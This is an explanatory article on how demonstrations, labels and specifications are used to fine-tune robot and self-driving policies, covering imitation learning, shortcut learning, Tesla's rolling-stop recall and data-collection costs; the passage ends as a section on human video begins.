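# Human feedback and training data in fine-tuning embodied AI

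## Embodied models and the kinds of feedback people give them

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, most often a robot or a car. For example, an embodied model might have to fold a shirt rather than describe how to fold one, as a chatbot would. People teach these models in several ways. They may steer a robot arm through a task while a computer records every movement, draw boxes around the pedestrians in a camera image, or watch a robot's attempt and mark it as a failure. Engineers then use these records for fine-tuning, which means taking a model that has already learned from a large body of data and training it further on a smaller, chosen set.

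### Perception models and control models

A perception model uses camera images or laser scans to estimate what is there, such as the position of each pedestrian or a map of the free space ahead. A control model, which researchers call a policy, turns observations into actions. People can usually check a perception model's output against the picture, but actions are harder to grade because more than one may be reasonable. A driver behind a parked van may reasonably wait or pull out, and a recording of the driver waiting doesn't show that pulling out would have been wrong.

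Engineers traditionally build a self-driving car from separate modules for perception, prediction of other road users, planning and control. This gives each module a clear target and makes failures easier to locate. But *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the interfaces between modules as brittle and notes that a detector's score may have little to do with how well the car plans.

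An end-to-end system learns the whole mapping from sensors to driving, with driving behaviour as the final objective. Some early systems went straight from camera images to steering commands, but many recent ones also estimate lanes, objects or occupied space along the way. They often learn these estimates from labelled sensor data, so end-to-end training can still require labelling work. Guan and colleagues also describe a shift in output from steering and throttle commands to a planned path. Engineers can check a path for collisions before a separate controller follows it, which is hard to do with only a steering angle.

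### What goes into a vision-language-action model and what comes out

The vision-language-action model (VLA) is a common end-to-end policy for general-purpose robots. Developers make one by adapting a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to relate images and text, to output robot actions. A current example is Physical Intelligence's π0.7 (Ai, Amin et al., 2026). At each decision, the model receives up to four camera views with a few past frames from each, the positions of the robot's joints, and a text prompt containing the instruction, such as "peel vegetables". A backbone of 4 billion parameters processes the images and text. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, uses the backbone's internal activations to produce the movement.

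Backbones vary widely in size. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) attaches an action network to a backbone of 552 billion parameters, while the widely used GR00T N1.7 has a backbone of 2 billion. General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can also control a robot without an action network, but they reason and review at every decision, which makes each one slow and costly. A VLA like ScaleVLA goes from images to motion without generating text.

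The model outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions predicted from a single observation. Each action is a list of numbers, typically a target angle for every joint or a target position for the hand. In π0.7, a chunk holds 50 actions, and most of its robots act 50 times a second, so one chunk covers a second of movement. A robot with two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, needs 14 numbers per action, or 700 per chunk. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 actions and then switches to a newer prediction. During those 0.3 to 0.5 seconds it runs open-loop, meaning new camera images do not affect what it does. A closed-loop policy would choose each action from a fresh observation.

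Nearly every large robot policy of recent years predicts chunks of actions, even though this means acting on stale images. Researchers still disagree about why chunking helps. One common explanation is that human movements are correlated over time in a way that step-by-step prediction misses. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) argue that this explanation is insufficient. They point to the delays in human reactions, which a policy can copy by acting on slightly old observations. They also point to an averaging effect, in which a model that predicts 50 steps ahead has in effect learned 50 predictors with different delays, and such a group tends to be more robust than any one member.

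### Pretraining, then fine-tuning

A VLA usually learns in stages. The backbone has already learned from web images and text. Developers then pretrain the policy on recordings from many robots and tasks. The pretraining set of *CogACT2* (2026) is typical of the present scale, with about 2.5 million episodes (recorded attempts at a task), or 9,844 hours, from real and simulated robots. Finally, developers fine-tune the policy on a smaller set of good recordings of the target task. Physical Intelligence compares this stage to the post-training of a chatbot, since pretraining supplies general knowledge of the physical world and fine-tuning makes the model do a particular task well.

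Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) explain why they trained *π0*, the first model of the same series, on recordings of mixed quality as well as skilled demonstrations. Skilled demonstrations contain few mistakes and therefore few recoveries, so a model trained only on them has no example to follow when something goes wrong. Mixed recordings do include recoveries, but a model trained only on them acts less efficiently. A model trained on both mostly imitates the skilled demonstrations but can still draw on the mixed recordings when it needs to recover.

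Fine-tuning can change only part of a model. Yu and colleagues leave the backbone unchanged and train only the action network and the layers that connect it to the backbone. In other systems, training on robot data also changes the backbone.

### The imitation objective

In a demonstration, a person performs the task, usually by steering the robot or driving the car. Training a policy to reproduce the recorded actions is imitation learning, and its plainest form, in which the model simply learns to predict what the person did, goes by the name of behavioural cloning. Write *o* for the observation, *ℓ* for the instruction and *A* for the chunk of actions that the person actually performed next. The policy π assigns some probability to *A*, and training adjusts the model's weights to

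maximise the average of log π(*A* | *o*, *ℓ*) over all recorded moments.

For example, a demonstrator might close a gripper that can only open, close or hold still. If the policy gives "close" a probability of 0.2, its score is the logarithm of 0.2, which is −1.61. Raising the probability to 0.8 raises the score to −0.22. A probability of 0.01 would score −4.61, so the score is worst when the policy puts nearly all its probability on the other actions.

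This formula does not account for whether the task succeeded. It treats every recorded action as correct, so a fumbled grasp counts as much as a clean one unless somebody removes it, labels it or gives it less weight. Much of the human work in fine-tuning goes into supplying this missing information about which actions were good.

Real joints also move continuously, and a model cannot list a probability for every possible angle. Some VLAs convert the movement into a finite set of tokens and predict those as a language model predicts words, so the objective applies unchanged. Another option is regression, in which the model outputs one chunk and training minimises its squared distance from the demonstrated one. A well-known weakness of regression is that it averages demonstrations that differ. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, the prediction with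 the smallest average squared error goes through the cup.

Flow matching avoids the averaging by teaching the model to turn random noise into an action. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) calls flow matching with action chunks a standard objective in current large-scale robotic systems. As a one-number example, suppose the demonstrated value for a joint is *A* = 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1.

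1. The training program draws a random number *z*, say −1.0, and a flow time τ between 0 and 1, say 0.25.
2. It mixes the two values: (1 − τ)*z* + τ*A* = 0.75 × (−1.0) + 0.25 × 0.6 = −0.6.
3. The network receives this mixture, the flow time, the robot's joint positions and the features that the backbone has extracted from the images and instruction. Its target is the direction from noise to action, *A* − *z* = 1.6, and training reduces the squared error of its answer.

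When the robot is running, there is no demonstrated value, so the model starts from fresh noise, predicts a direction, moves part of the way and predicts again. If it takes four steps of 0.25 and correctly predicts 1.6 each time, the value goes from −1.0 to −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. In a real model, all the numbers in the chunk move together, the predicted direction changes along the way, and different starting noise can lead to a different valid movement, such as going around the left of the cup instead of the right. ScaleVLA takes four steps, π0.7 five and π0 ten.

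Diffusion, an older method related to flow matching, also generates actions by removing noise in steps. Neither method computes the log-probability exactly, but Ai and colleagues note that flow matching optimises an approximate lower bound on it, so the objective above is still the right way to think about training. The cup example needs more caution, because Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Much Ado About Noising* that on common robot benchmarks these policies succeed through step-by-step refinement combined with the noise added in training, not through keeping several options apart.

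### Compounding error

Supervised learning assumes that a model's inputs in use will be similar to those in training. A policy breaks that assumption because its actions determine its next inputs. If a gripper stops a centimetre to the left of a cup handle, in a position that no demonstration passed through, the policy's next prediction is less reliable, and the robot may drift even further from the training data. This is called compounding error. It also affects self-driving cars, since a car that strays towards the kerb gets a view that rarely appears in recordings of good human drivers.

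*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic account of how errors compound in imitation learning. If a policy errs with probability ε at each step in states that the demonstrator visited, one would expect *T*ε mistakes over *T* steps in those states. But when the policy acts on its own, its mistakes can lead it into other states, and the expected number can reach the order of *T*²ε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 in the first case, while the bound in the second is 10.

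That is a worst case, and later theoretical work has revised it in both directions. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that with the log-probability objective, longer tasks do not have to require more data, provided the model can represent the expert and the total reward per episode stays within a fixed range. Their analysis also covers text generation, where a language model likewise continues from its own earlier words.

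Robots fare worse, as *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) explains. The reassuring results require the learner to match the expert's actions exactly most of the time, which a model can do when choosing words but not when outputting joint angles. The paper proves that for smooth, simple policies the error in execution can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is simple and the physical system damps disturbances by itself. For example, if each step enlarged a deviation by a tenth, an error of 1 millimetre would become about 12 centimetres after 50 steps.

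Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long action chunks prevent the exponential growth of errors when the system is stable without feedback from the policy, as an arm with a good low-level position controller roughly is. The policy then has fewer chances to react badly to its own small errors. Chunks don't guarantee this in an unstable system, where perfect demonstrations alone are not enough in the worst case and the data has to include states off the ideal path. Demonstrators can supply some of these states by adding disturbances, or a person can correct the policy in the states it reaches by itself.

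### How this differs from feedback on text

A chatbot's developer can send the same prompt a thousand times and show a rater any two of the answers. The answers cost little to produce, a bad one breaks nothing, and the prompt stays the same. A robot's attempt lasts as long as the physical task, and somebody then has to reset the scene, for example by unfolding a shirt or putting a cup back, and can never recreate it exactly. Park and Levine list this imperfect repeatability and the expense of human data among the reasons why robot learning is hard to study scientifically. A bad attempt can also damage the robot, the objects around it or a person, so developers cannot simply let a weak policy try everything and grade the results.

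Showing the model a better answer is harder too. A rater who dislikes a paragraph can rewrite it, but nobody can type out 700 joint angles. The usual solution is teleoperation, in which a person moves controls and the robot follows. Potter (2026) describes the drawbacks in *How to Train Your Robot*: every operator needs a robot, the controls are clumsy, and the operator often feels nothing of what the robot touches. Operators sometimes forget that they are connected to the robot and move too suddenly for it to handle. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training. Robotics also has no existing stock of data comparable to the text on the web.

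Because demonstrations are expensive, developers combine them with other forms of feedback that are easier for people to give or that cover what demonstrations leave out.

| Form of feedback | What it tells the model | What it costs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Which actions to take at each moment along one way of doing the task | Performing the whole task, usually through the robot and at the robot's pace |
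| Sensor label | What an image or laser scan contains, and where | Marking objects frame by frame, with no robot present |
| Quality score | How well an existing episode went, for example from 1 to 5 | Watching the recording and choosing a number; marking each mistake takes longer |
| Rating or comparison | How good an action or trajectory is, or which of two is better, but not what the best one would be | Watching one or more attempts and making a judgment on which others may disagree |
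| Correction | What to do in a state that the policy reached by itself, often just after an error | Supervising the robot live and taking over in time |
| Success label | Whether an attempt reached the goal, but not which action decided it | A yes or no per attempt, plus the work of running the attempt and resetting the scene |

The forms of feedback differ enormously in how much information they provide per episode. A 30-second demonstration at 50 actions a second contains 1,500 recorded actions, while a success label on an attempt of the same length is a single yes or no. The count somewhat overstates the demonstration's information, since neighbouring actions are nearly identical. The actions also all lie on the path that a person chose, whereas the success label is about what the policy itself did.

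## Deciding which behaviours the examples should teach

Someone has to decide what counts as a folded shirt before anyone can mark a robot's attempt at folding one as a success. Demonstrators need that decision too, because imitation learning copies whatever they do. If nobody decides in advance, each operator and labeller decides separately, and the model learns a mixture of their habits. Developers can avoid this by writing a behaviour specification, which describes the target behaviour precisely enough that two people watching the same recording would usually judge it the same way.

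### From a vague goal to usable criteria

The scoring rubrics that Ai and colleagues used to test π0.7 show that "fold the shirt" can be judged by different standards. In one test, the shirt starts flat on the table and the robot can earn six points. Each of three folds earns a point if the folded edge is within 5 inches of the intended line, and a scorer gives up to three more points by comparing the result with a chart of finished folds. Only a score of six counts as success. Their laundry test requires only a successful fold and proper placement on the pile, so a slightly crooked shirt might pass it but fail the first test.

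These rubrics score finished attempts, but a developer can write the same kind of criteria before the first demonstration. The criteria can cover how the robot does the task as well as the outcome. For example, the espresso rubric requires the steps in a fixed order, and a robot driving through a door earns a point for not bumping the doorway. The criteria should also include a time limit, since a robot that takes 40 minutes over one shirt has arguably failed at the task.

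An act that must never happen should fail the whole attempt, because under a points system good work elsewhere can outweigh it. In the table-setting test, each of seven items earns a point, and a critically wrong placement can lose a point. A robot that places six items well but balances a plate over the table's edge would score 5, while one that places four well and leaves the rest in the bin would score 4. Most people would prefer the second, more cautious robot.

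The rubrics contain no rule for when the robot should stop and ask for help. An operator who notices a gripper caught in a sleeve will free it or call a technician, but the model can learn to do something similar only if the specification requires examples of such cases and operators record them.

A specification can also be too strict. On the small robot that supplied most of the folding data, operators often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. When π0.7 folded shirts on a larger robot, for which it had no folding data, it lowered the gripper straight down onto the cloth, which suits that robot's arms better. Under a rule requiring the tilted grasp, this sensible adaptation would have been an error.

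Testing people against the criteria shows whether the criteria are realistic. Ten expert operators, folding shirts on the larger robot for the first time, met the six-point standard in 80.6% of attempts, about the same as the model's 80%. A standard that skilled operators miss about a fifth of the time will exclude many of their demonstrations, at least until they have practised.

### Typical driving and lawful driving

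For shirt folding, a skilled demonstrator is usually a good example to copy. Driving is harder because competent drivers routinely break minor rules, such as slowing at a stop sign without fully stopping. A developer has to decide whether the car should do the same.

In 2022, Tesla submitted a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* describes a "rolling stop" function in the beta version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software. The function let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla designed it to do this, so the behaviour wasn't a bad habit that a model had picked up from its data.

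The function worked only if the driver had switched it on in the settings and the car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph with sufficient visibility. No relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists could be near the junction, and every road into it had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

Tesla released the function in October 2020, met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss it, and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and a software update disabled the function. Tesla knew of no related collisions or injuries. The filing lists all the cars as defective, even though the software was doing what its designers intended.

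A rolling stop that a model had learned from human drivers would be harder to remove, because no single setting would control it. Developers would have to find the recordings responsible and exclude or relabel them, or overrule the model from outside. Woven by Toyota's *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* describes an older system that took the second approach. A neural network trained on examples planned the car's path, and a small rule-based layer then enforced certain behaviours, such as keeping a minimum distance from a red light. This works for rules that engineers can state exactly, but it helps less with instructions like "drive considerately".

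Public evidence on how developers choose which drivers to imitate is mostly second-hand. According to a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, quoted in Greenspun (2023), Tesla had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars by early 2023 for its learned planner project. Human labellers graded the videos, and Tesla trained only on those in which the driver had handled the situation well. Musk told the labellers to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do".

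That phrase favours smooth and considerate driving, but it doesn't settle the stop-sign question, since a passenger may give five stars to a driver who rolls through an empty junction. Labellers need a further instruction for such cases. Quartz, summarising a Business Insider investigation, reports that some Tesla workers said they were told to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs. One former worker called this "a driver-first mentality". These accounts are recollections rather than Tesla's written guidelines, and they do not show how the instruction affected the finished software.

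The conflict between habit and law remains. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations with Full Self-Driving in use, including running red lights and driving against the direction of travel during a lane change (Carrier Management, 2025). A car can run a red light because it failed to detect the light or because it learned from drivers who ran one, so the reports alone aren't enough to tell whether the choice of examples was at fault.

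### Who decides

Tesla set the conditions for the rolling stop, customers chose whether to switch it on, and Tesla withdrew it after talks with the regulator almost 15 months after its release. Engineers and labellers make their choices much earlier, and often nobody outside the company knows about them.

Customers can also influence the data, some more than others. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* cites an earlier Business Insider report that managers told labellers to prioritise flaws experienced by Musk and by people who post videos of hands-free driving. If so, the roads those people use would get more careful attention than those most owners use.

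Operators decide whatever the specification leaves out, such as which sleeve to fold first. They will probably also be the first to notice that a criterion is impossible to meet. In one reasonable division, the law would set limits that nobody in the company can relax, and customers would choose among acceptable options, such as styles of fold. Engineers would then write the result down where operators can challenge it.

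### Why examples leave the behaviour open

Even with a good specification and perfect demonstrations, the data may fit more than one behaviour. Suppose operators always fold shirts at a white table and put them in a bag at a wooden one. A model that follows the instruction and a model that responds only to the table would predict the same actions in every recording. They would score equally on the imitation objective, so training would not favour the right one. The two would act differently if someone asked for a shirt to be put in a bag at the white table.

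*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the classic account of this problem. In its example, a model learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the model may learn to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model fails to brake for a pedestrian. A model whose images leave out the dashboard drives better, even though it has less information.

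De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous action on the screen. The model then predicted held-out demonstrations more accurately but played worse. They also cite a simulated driving experiment that compared models with and without the car's past positions as input. The model with past positions had a lower prediction error (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989) but averaged more collisions (6.49 against 3.38), though both collision counts varied widely.

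Their remedy was to train one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then try different subsets and favour those that led to the highest reward. On two simple control tasks, this took tens of trial episodes. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) objects that the argument confuses causality with covariate shift, the mismatch between training and use that underlies compounding error. It proposes measuring that mismatch and adjusting for it directly. The dispute affects which remedy to try, but under either explanation, a good score on held-out demonstrations is weak evidence that a policy has learned the intended rule. π0.7 does use past frames, but its developers remove them from 30% of training examples, so it also has to learn to act without them.

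Large robot datasets make a similar error likely because they combine data from many laboratories, each with its own room, cameras and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies in simulation to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in another part of their training data. This reliance on irrelevant features is called shortcut learning.

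Xing and colleagues measure how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as the camera's viewpoint, is associated with the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two equally large collections that share no viewpoints and no tasks, the result is

4 / (*C* + 4),

where *C* is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two collections, in bits. If each collection has one viewpoint and one task, *C* is 0 and the measure is 1, so the viewpoint gives the task away completely. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, every one of these contributes 2 bits, *C* is 8, and the measure falls to one third. The viewpoint still reveals which collection a recording came from, though, and only overlap between the collections can remove that clue.

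More variety can even lower performance. The formula assumes that viewpoints and tasks vary independently within each collection. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, one model's success rate on new combinations dropped to zero.

They also fine-tuned π0 on a real arm, with one object always filmed from one viewpoint and a second object from another. When they swapped the viewpoints, the model succeeded only 20% of the time and often carried out the wrong instruction. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Success on the swapped combinations rose to 75%, and the model stopped carrying out the wrong instruction. The new demonstrations didn't contain those combinations, so the model must have learned something more general about viewpoints. Using an image generator to produce the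 missing views of the existing recordings also helped, but raised success only to 55%. The experiment was small, but it gives a good reason to collect data that connects otherwise separate sets.

Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could act against the patterns in its training data. In that data, clearing a table means putting trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate bin. In "Reverse Bussing", the robot had to do the opposite with 12 objects. In "Reverse Fridge to Microwave", it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the developers had collected recordings only in the other direction. π0.7 did significantly better than its predecessors on both tests. On the microwave task, however, it depended on subgoal images, which are pictures generated by a separate model to show how the scene should look shortly afterwards. The developers also caution that their dataset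 is so large that it may contain related behaviour elsewhere.

These tests reward obedience, which may not be what a household wants. A robot that throws the plates away when asked has followed its instruction, but perhaps it should have checked first. The people who write the specification have to decide which behaviour they want.

Some instructions can be read in two ways. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, examined the failures of two VLAs on simulated tasks and classed 47% of the failing instructions for one and 50% for the other as misunderstandings of the task. For example, "the middle bowl" meant the middle of a row on the table, but the policy took the bowl in the middle of the camera image. A single annotator assigned the categories, so the percentages are rough. A developer can prevent some of this confusion by defining such words and then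 recording scenes in which the two readings lead to different bowls.

### A worked specification for folding a shirt

Suppose a developer wants a home robot to respond correctly to "fold the shirt". The 5-inch tolerance below comes from the π0.7 rubric, and the other details are illustrative.

| Part of the specification | Rule for demonstrators and labellers |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Sleeves tucked in, each folded edge within 5 inches of the intended line, shirt on top of the pile |
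| Manner | Any grasp and any order of folds; "left sleeve" always means the wearer's left |
| Time limit | Three minutes from the first touch |
| Forbidden acts | Tearing the cloth, knocking over the pile or touching a person; any of these fails the attempt |
| When to stop and ask | After two failed grasps at the same spot, or if the item is not a shirt; the robot opens its grippers and turns on a help lamp |

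Under these rules, a labeller would fail a perfect fold that took four minutes and pass a slightly crooked one that took two. But a set of demonstrations could follow every rule and still teach the wrong thing, so the developer also lists the wrong lessons the robot is likely to draw and the examples that would contradict them.

| Wrong reading | Examples that rule it out |
|---|---|
| A shirt on the white table should be folded, whatever the instruction | Folding and bagging at both tables |
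| The left sleeve is the one on the right of the picture, which is true when the shirt lies face up with its collar away from the camera | Shirts with the collar towards the camera, and shirts lying face down |
| The robot should stop when the help lamp is on | Recordings of stops with the lamp out of the camera's view |

The third of these is the brake-light mistake again, since the lamp comes on as a result of stopping.

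The contrasting examples can be a minority of the data. Suppose the developer has 100 recordings of folding at the white table and 100 of bagging at the wooden one, and adds 25 of each task at the other table. Each table is now paired with its usual task in only 100 of 125 recordings. If the choice between folding and bagging were a single decision, a model that looked only at the table would score best by giving the usual task a probability of 0.8. Its average score would be 0.8 × (−0.22) + 0.2 × (−1.61), or about −0.50, while a model that followed the instruction could approach 0. Training would then favour following the instruction, provided that the new recordings otherwise resemble the old ones. If the operators wore red shirts only in the new recordings, a model could score just as well by ignoring the instruction and learning that a red shirt means the task is not the usual one for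 that table.

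## Recording and describing demonstrations

Once a developer has a specification, people have to record examples that follow it. They can steer the robot, hold a copy of its gripper, wear a camera while they work with their own hands or, if the machine is a car, drive it. Recordings made on the robot need the least conversion but cost the most, so many companies collect huge amounts of video of human hands and hope to need only a little robot data as well.

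### What each method captures and what it misses

In teleoperation, the computer stores the robot's commands, joint positions and camera images. The policy later uses the same cameras and joints, so nobody has to translate the movements. Stanford Engineering reports that researchers strapped themselves in behind the arms of Stanford's Mobile ALOHA robot and guided them through a task about 50 times. The recordings usually lack touch data. Motor currents give a rough idea of effort, but unless the fingers have pressure sensors, nothing measures how hard they squeeze. The equipment is also bulky, so much of the work happens in purpose-built halls. An interviewee in Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026) said these halls lack the complexity of real factories.

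With a handheld gripper, people can record demonstrations without a robot. The demonstrator holds a pair of robotic pincers with a camera attached, and software works out from the video how the pincers moved and when they closed. The robot can carry its camera in the same place, so its close-up view matches the recording. *Where AI is creating jobs for humans* (The Star, 2026) describes a worker using such pincers to pick up plates and unscrew a water bottle in a test kitchen at Objectways, an Indian data company. The recording doesn't involve the robot's arm, and a person can easily twist a wrist into a position that the robot cannot reach, so engineers have to check each path against the robot's limits. Most of these devices also don't measure force.

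Head-mounted cameras interfere least with the work and can record all ten fingers in real shops and homes. But the video contains no robot actions, shows human hands where the robot will have grippers, and shifts whenever the wearer's head moves. It also leaves out what the hands feel. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), a report for the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a seamstress who judges by touch whether the cloth is aligned and adjusts her force accordingly. Additional sensors can record some of the movement that video misses. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used Apple's Vision Pro headset to track every joint of both hands during 829 hours of recording. Dawn reports that some Indian contributors wear motion sensors on their wrists, hands and legs.

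Ordinary driving avoids most of these problems. The car can record the driver's steering and pedal inputs along with views from the cameras that the policy will use. Gasgoo's *The Second Half of Embodied AI* (2026) reports the complaint that robot developers have no data supply comparable to the one from cars already on the road. But the recording doesn't show why the driver acted, such as whether they slowed down because of a pedestrian's glance or a passenger's request to stop. Pricing the data by the hour also makes little sense when people would be driving anyway. The developer pays to transmit the clips and find the useful ones, as in Tesla's grading of customers' videos.

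### From a recording to a training example

Fernando Flores operates robot arms at Encord, a San Francisco start-up that sells movement data. He can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee, according to the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*. The arms pick up the pot, pour, and put it back in the coffee maker. Then Flores empties the mug into the pot by hand and starts again. As an illustration, suppose one of these episodes lasts 30 seconds, with 30 camera images and 50 actions recorded each second.

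Engineers first put the images and joint readings on a common clock. If an image is 80 milliseconds older than the reading stored with it, and the gripper moves at 25 centimetres a second, the image shows the gripper 2 centimetres behind its recorded position. A constant delay does little harm if the robot has the same delay when it is used. A delay that varies between recording sessions is worse, because the model may learn to close the gripper sometimes too early and sometimes too late.

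An annotator then cuts the 2 seconds before the arms move and the 4 seconds after they finish. The remaining 24 seconds contain 1,200 actions, which the annotator divides into subtasks.

| Time | Name of the subtask | Actions | Mistakes marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–9 s | Pick up the coffee pot by its handle | 350 | Gripper closes beside the handle, 5.0–6.5 s |
| 9–19 s | Pour coffee into the mug | 500 | None |
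| 19–26 s | Put the pot back in the coffee maker | 350 | None |

All annotators need the same rule for where a subtask ends. "Pick up the coffee pot" could end when the gripper closes or when the pot leaves the hotplate, and either rule works if everyone uses it. The episode also keeps the instruction for the whole task, such as "pour a cup of coffee", so the model can learn to follow commands for both whole tasks and subtasks.

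An action chunk can cross the boundary between two steps. A chunk of 50 actions that starts at 8.6 seconds ends at 9.6, so 20 of its actions belong to picking up the pot and 30 to pouring. If the chunk is labeled only "pick up the coffee pot", the model learns to start pouring without an instruction to pour. Engineers can prevent this by leaving those 30 actions out of the training loss.

The marked mistake covers 75 actions, from when the gripper closes on air until it opens again. The second, successful grasp stays unmarked because it is a good example of recovery. The mark lets the developer later treat the failed grasp differently from the rest. Encord is stricter about some errors. Flores deletes any attempt in which coffee spills, and more than three consecutive mistakes within 15 seconds also make a recording unusable. This gives clients clean demonstrations but discards the kind of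 recoveries π0's developers wanted to keep.

Software can now search for frozen images or joints that jump further than the motors allow, while a second person compares the labels with the video. A stricter check is to put the mug back in its original place and replay the commands on the robot. If the episode passes, it yields 1,151 training examples, one for each starting point that is followed by a full chunk of actions. The example at 12 seconds consists of the images and joint positions at that moment, the words "pour coffee into the mug" and the next 50 actions.

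### How an operator's habits enter the data

Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots* notes that habits and skill vary between collectors even after shared training. Even a harmless habit can cause problems for a policy trained on the recordings. If an operator always holds the gripper still for half a second before closing it, a recording at 50 actions a second contains 25 moments labelled "hold still" and one labelled "close", all with nearly the same image. A policy that chooses one action at a time and has no memory would learn to close with a probability of about 1 in 26 at each step. Its average pause would match the operator's, but about one pause in fifty would last more than two seconds. Predicting actions in chunks reduces this problem because a single prediction can include both the wait and the grasp.

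Flores deliberately moves the mug and changes what stands around the coffee maker so that the model can't just memorise one path. Local customs matter too. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), an Objectways employee said that a robot used to India's steel plates might grip an American ceramic plate hard enough to smash it. For this reason, the company also pays Americans to film their housework. This footage might teach a robot what American kitchens look like, but a head camera wouldn't record how gently people grip their plates.

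Developers can at least store an anonymous operator code with each episode. They can then check whether one operator recorded all the demonstrations with blue mugs and, if so, ask someone else to record some before the model learns to associate blue mugs with the first operator's style.

### What an hour costs

Published hourly prices mix up hours worked, hours accepted by the platform and hours accepted by the customer. 易 tried a crowdsourcing platform run by the Chinese company 觅蜂科技, which lends cameras to ordinary people. 易 recorded about 30 minutes of wiping tables and similar chores, and the platform accepted just over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan for them. It can reject footage because something blocked the lens or the task was incomplete. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* gives figures for teleoperation in China, and The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for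 human-collected training data* gives figures for handheld grippers. In the table, 20 yuan is about 3 US dollars.

| What the money pays for | Amount per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing a head camera in a garment factory, on top of wages | 10 yuan | 易 |
| Filming chores for the crowdsourcing platform | 20–45 yuan per accepted hour, less camera rental | 易 |
| Working with a handheld gripper | About 20 yuan | The Standard |
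| Steering a robot | 21–26 yuan per hour of the shift | *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* |
| Buying data recorded without a robot | 100–300 yuan | 易 |
| Buying teleoperated data in China | 500–1,000 yuan | 易 |
| Buying data from Encord | Up to $1,000 | Miami Herald |

Collectors earn similar amounts whichever device they use, so wages alone don't explain why teleoperated data costs several times as much. Much of the difference comes from the robot and from time that produces nothing usable. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* derives a labour cost of 265 to 2,244 yuan per hour of robot movement from disclosures by the robot maker AgiBot. If that were all operators' wages, even the lowest figure would mean about ten paid hours for each recorded hour. Another maker, Leju, sold its humanoid robots for an average of 308,100 yuan in 2025. If such a robot produced 1,000 usable hours before it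 wore out, it would add 308 yuan to the cost of each hour. Some Chinese data factories may therefore be selling below cost.

For video recorded without a robot, preparation can cost more than filming. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert who told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare. This single estimate doesn't fit well with the selling price of 100 to 300 yuan. The expert may have meant custom footage with detailed labels and hand tracking, while the lower price may cover simpler recordings. Buyers of custom footage may specify everything from the lighting to the movements. They may also demand exclusive rights, so the vendor has to recover the whole cost from one sale.

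Collectors bear some of the financial risk because the crowdsourcing platform pays only for footage it accepts. Suppose someone records for six hours and the platform accepts three quarters of the footage. At the basic rate of 20 yuan per accepted hour, they earn 90 yuan, or 71 after paying the promotional camera rental of 19 yuan a day. That is about 12 yuan per hour of recording. The advertised rate of 45 yuan includes the highest daily bonus.

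### What human video adds and what it leaves to the robot

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots can learn from cheap video, using 20,854 hours of first-person footage from homes, shops and workshops. The researchers first had to turn the video into actions. If the wearer's head shifts 5 centimetres to the right while a hand rests on the table, the hand moves 5 centimetres to the left relative to the camera. Software estimates the camera's movement and adds it back to recover the wrist's true movement, which is zero in this example. It also locates 21 points on the hand and calculates joint angles that would bring a robot hand into a similar pose. The robot hand has 22 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, and the software keeps each within its limits.

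Training then had three stages.

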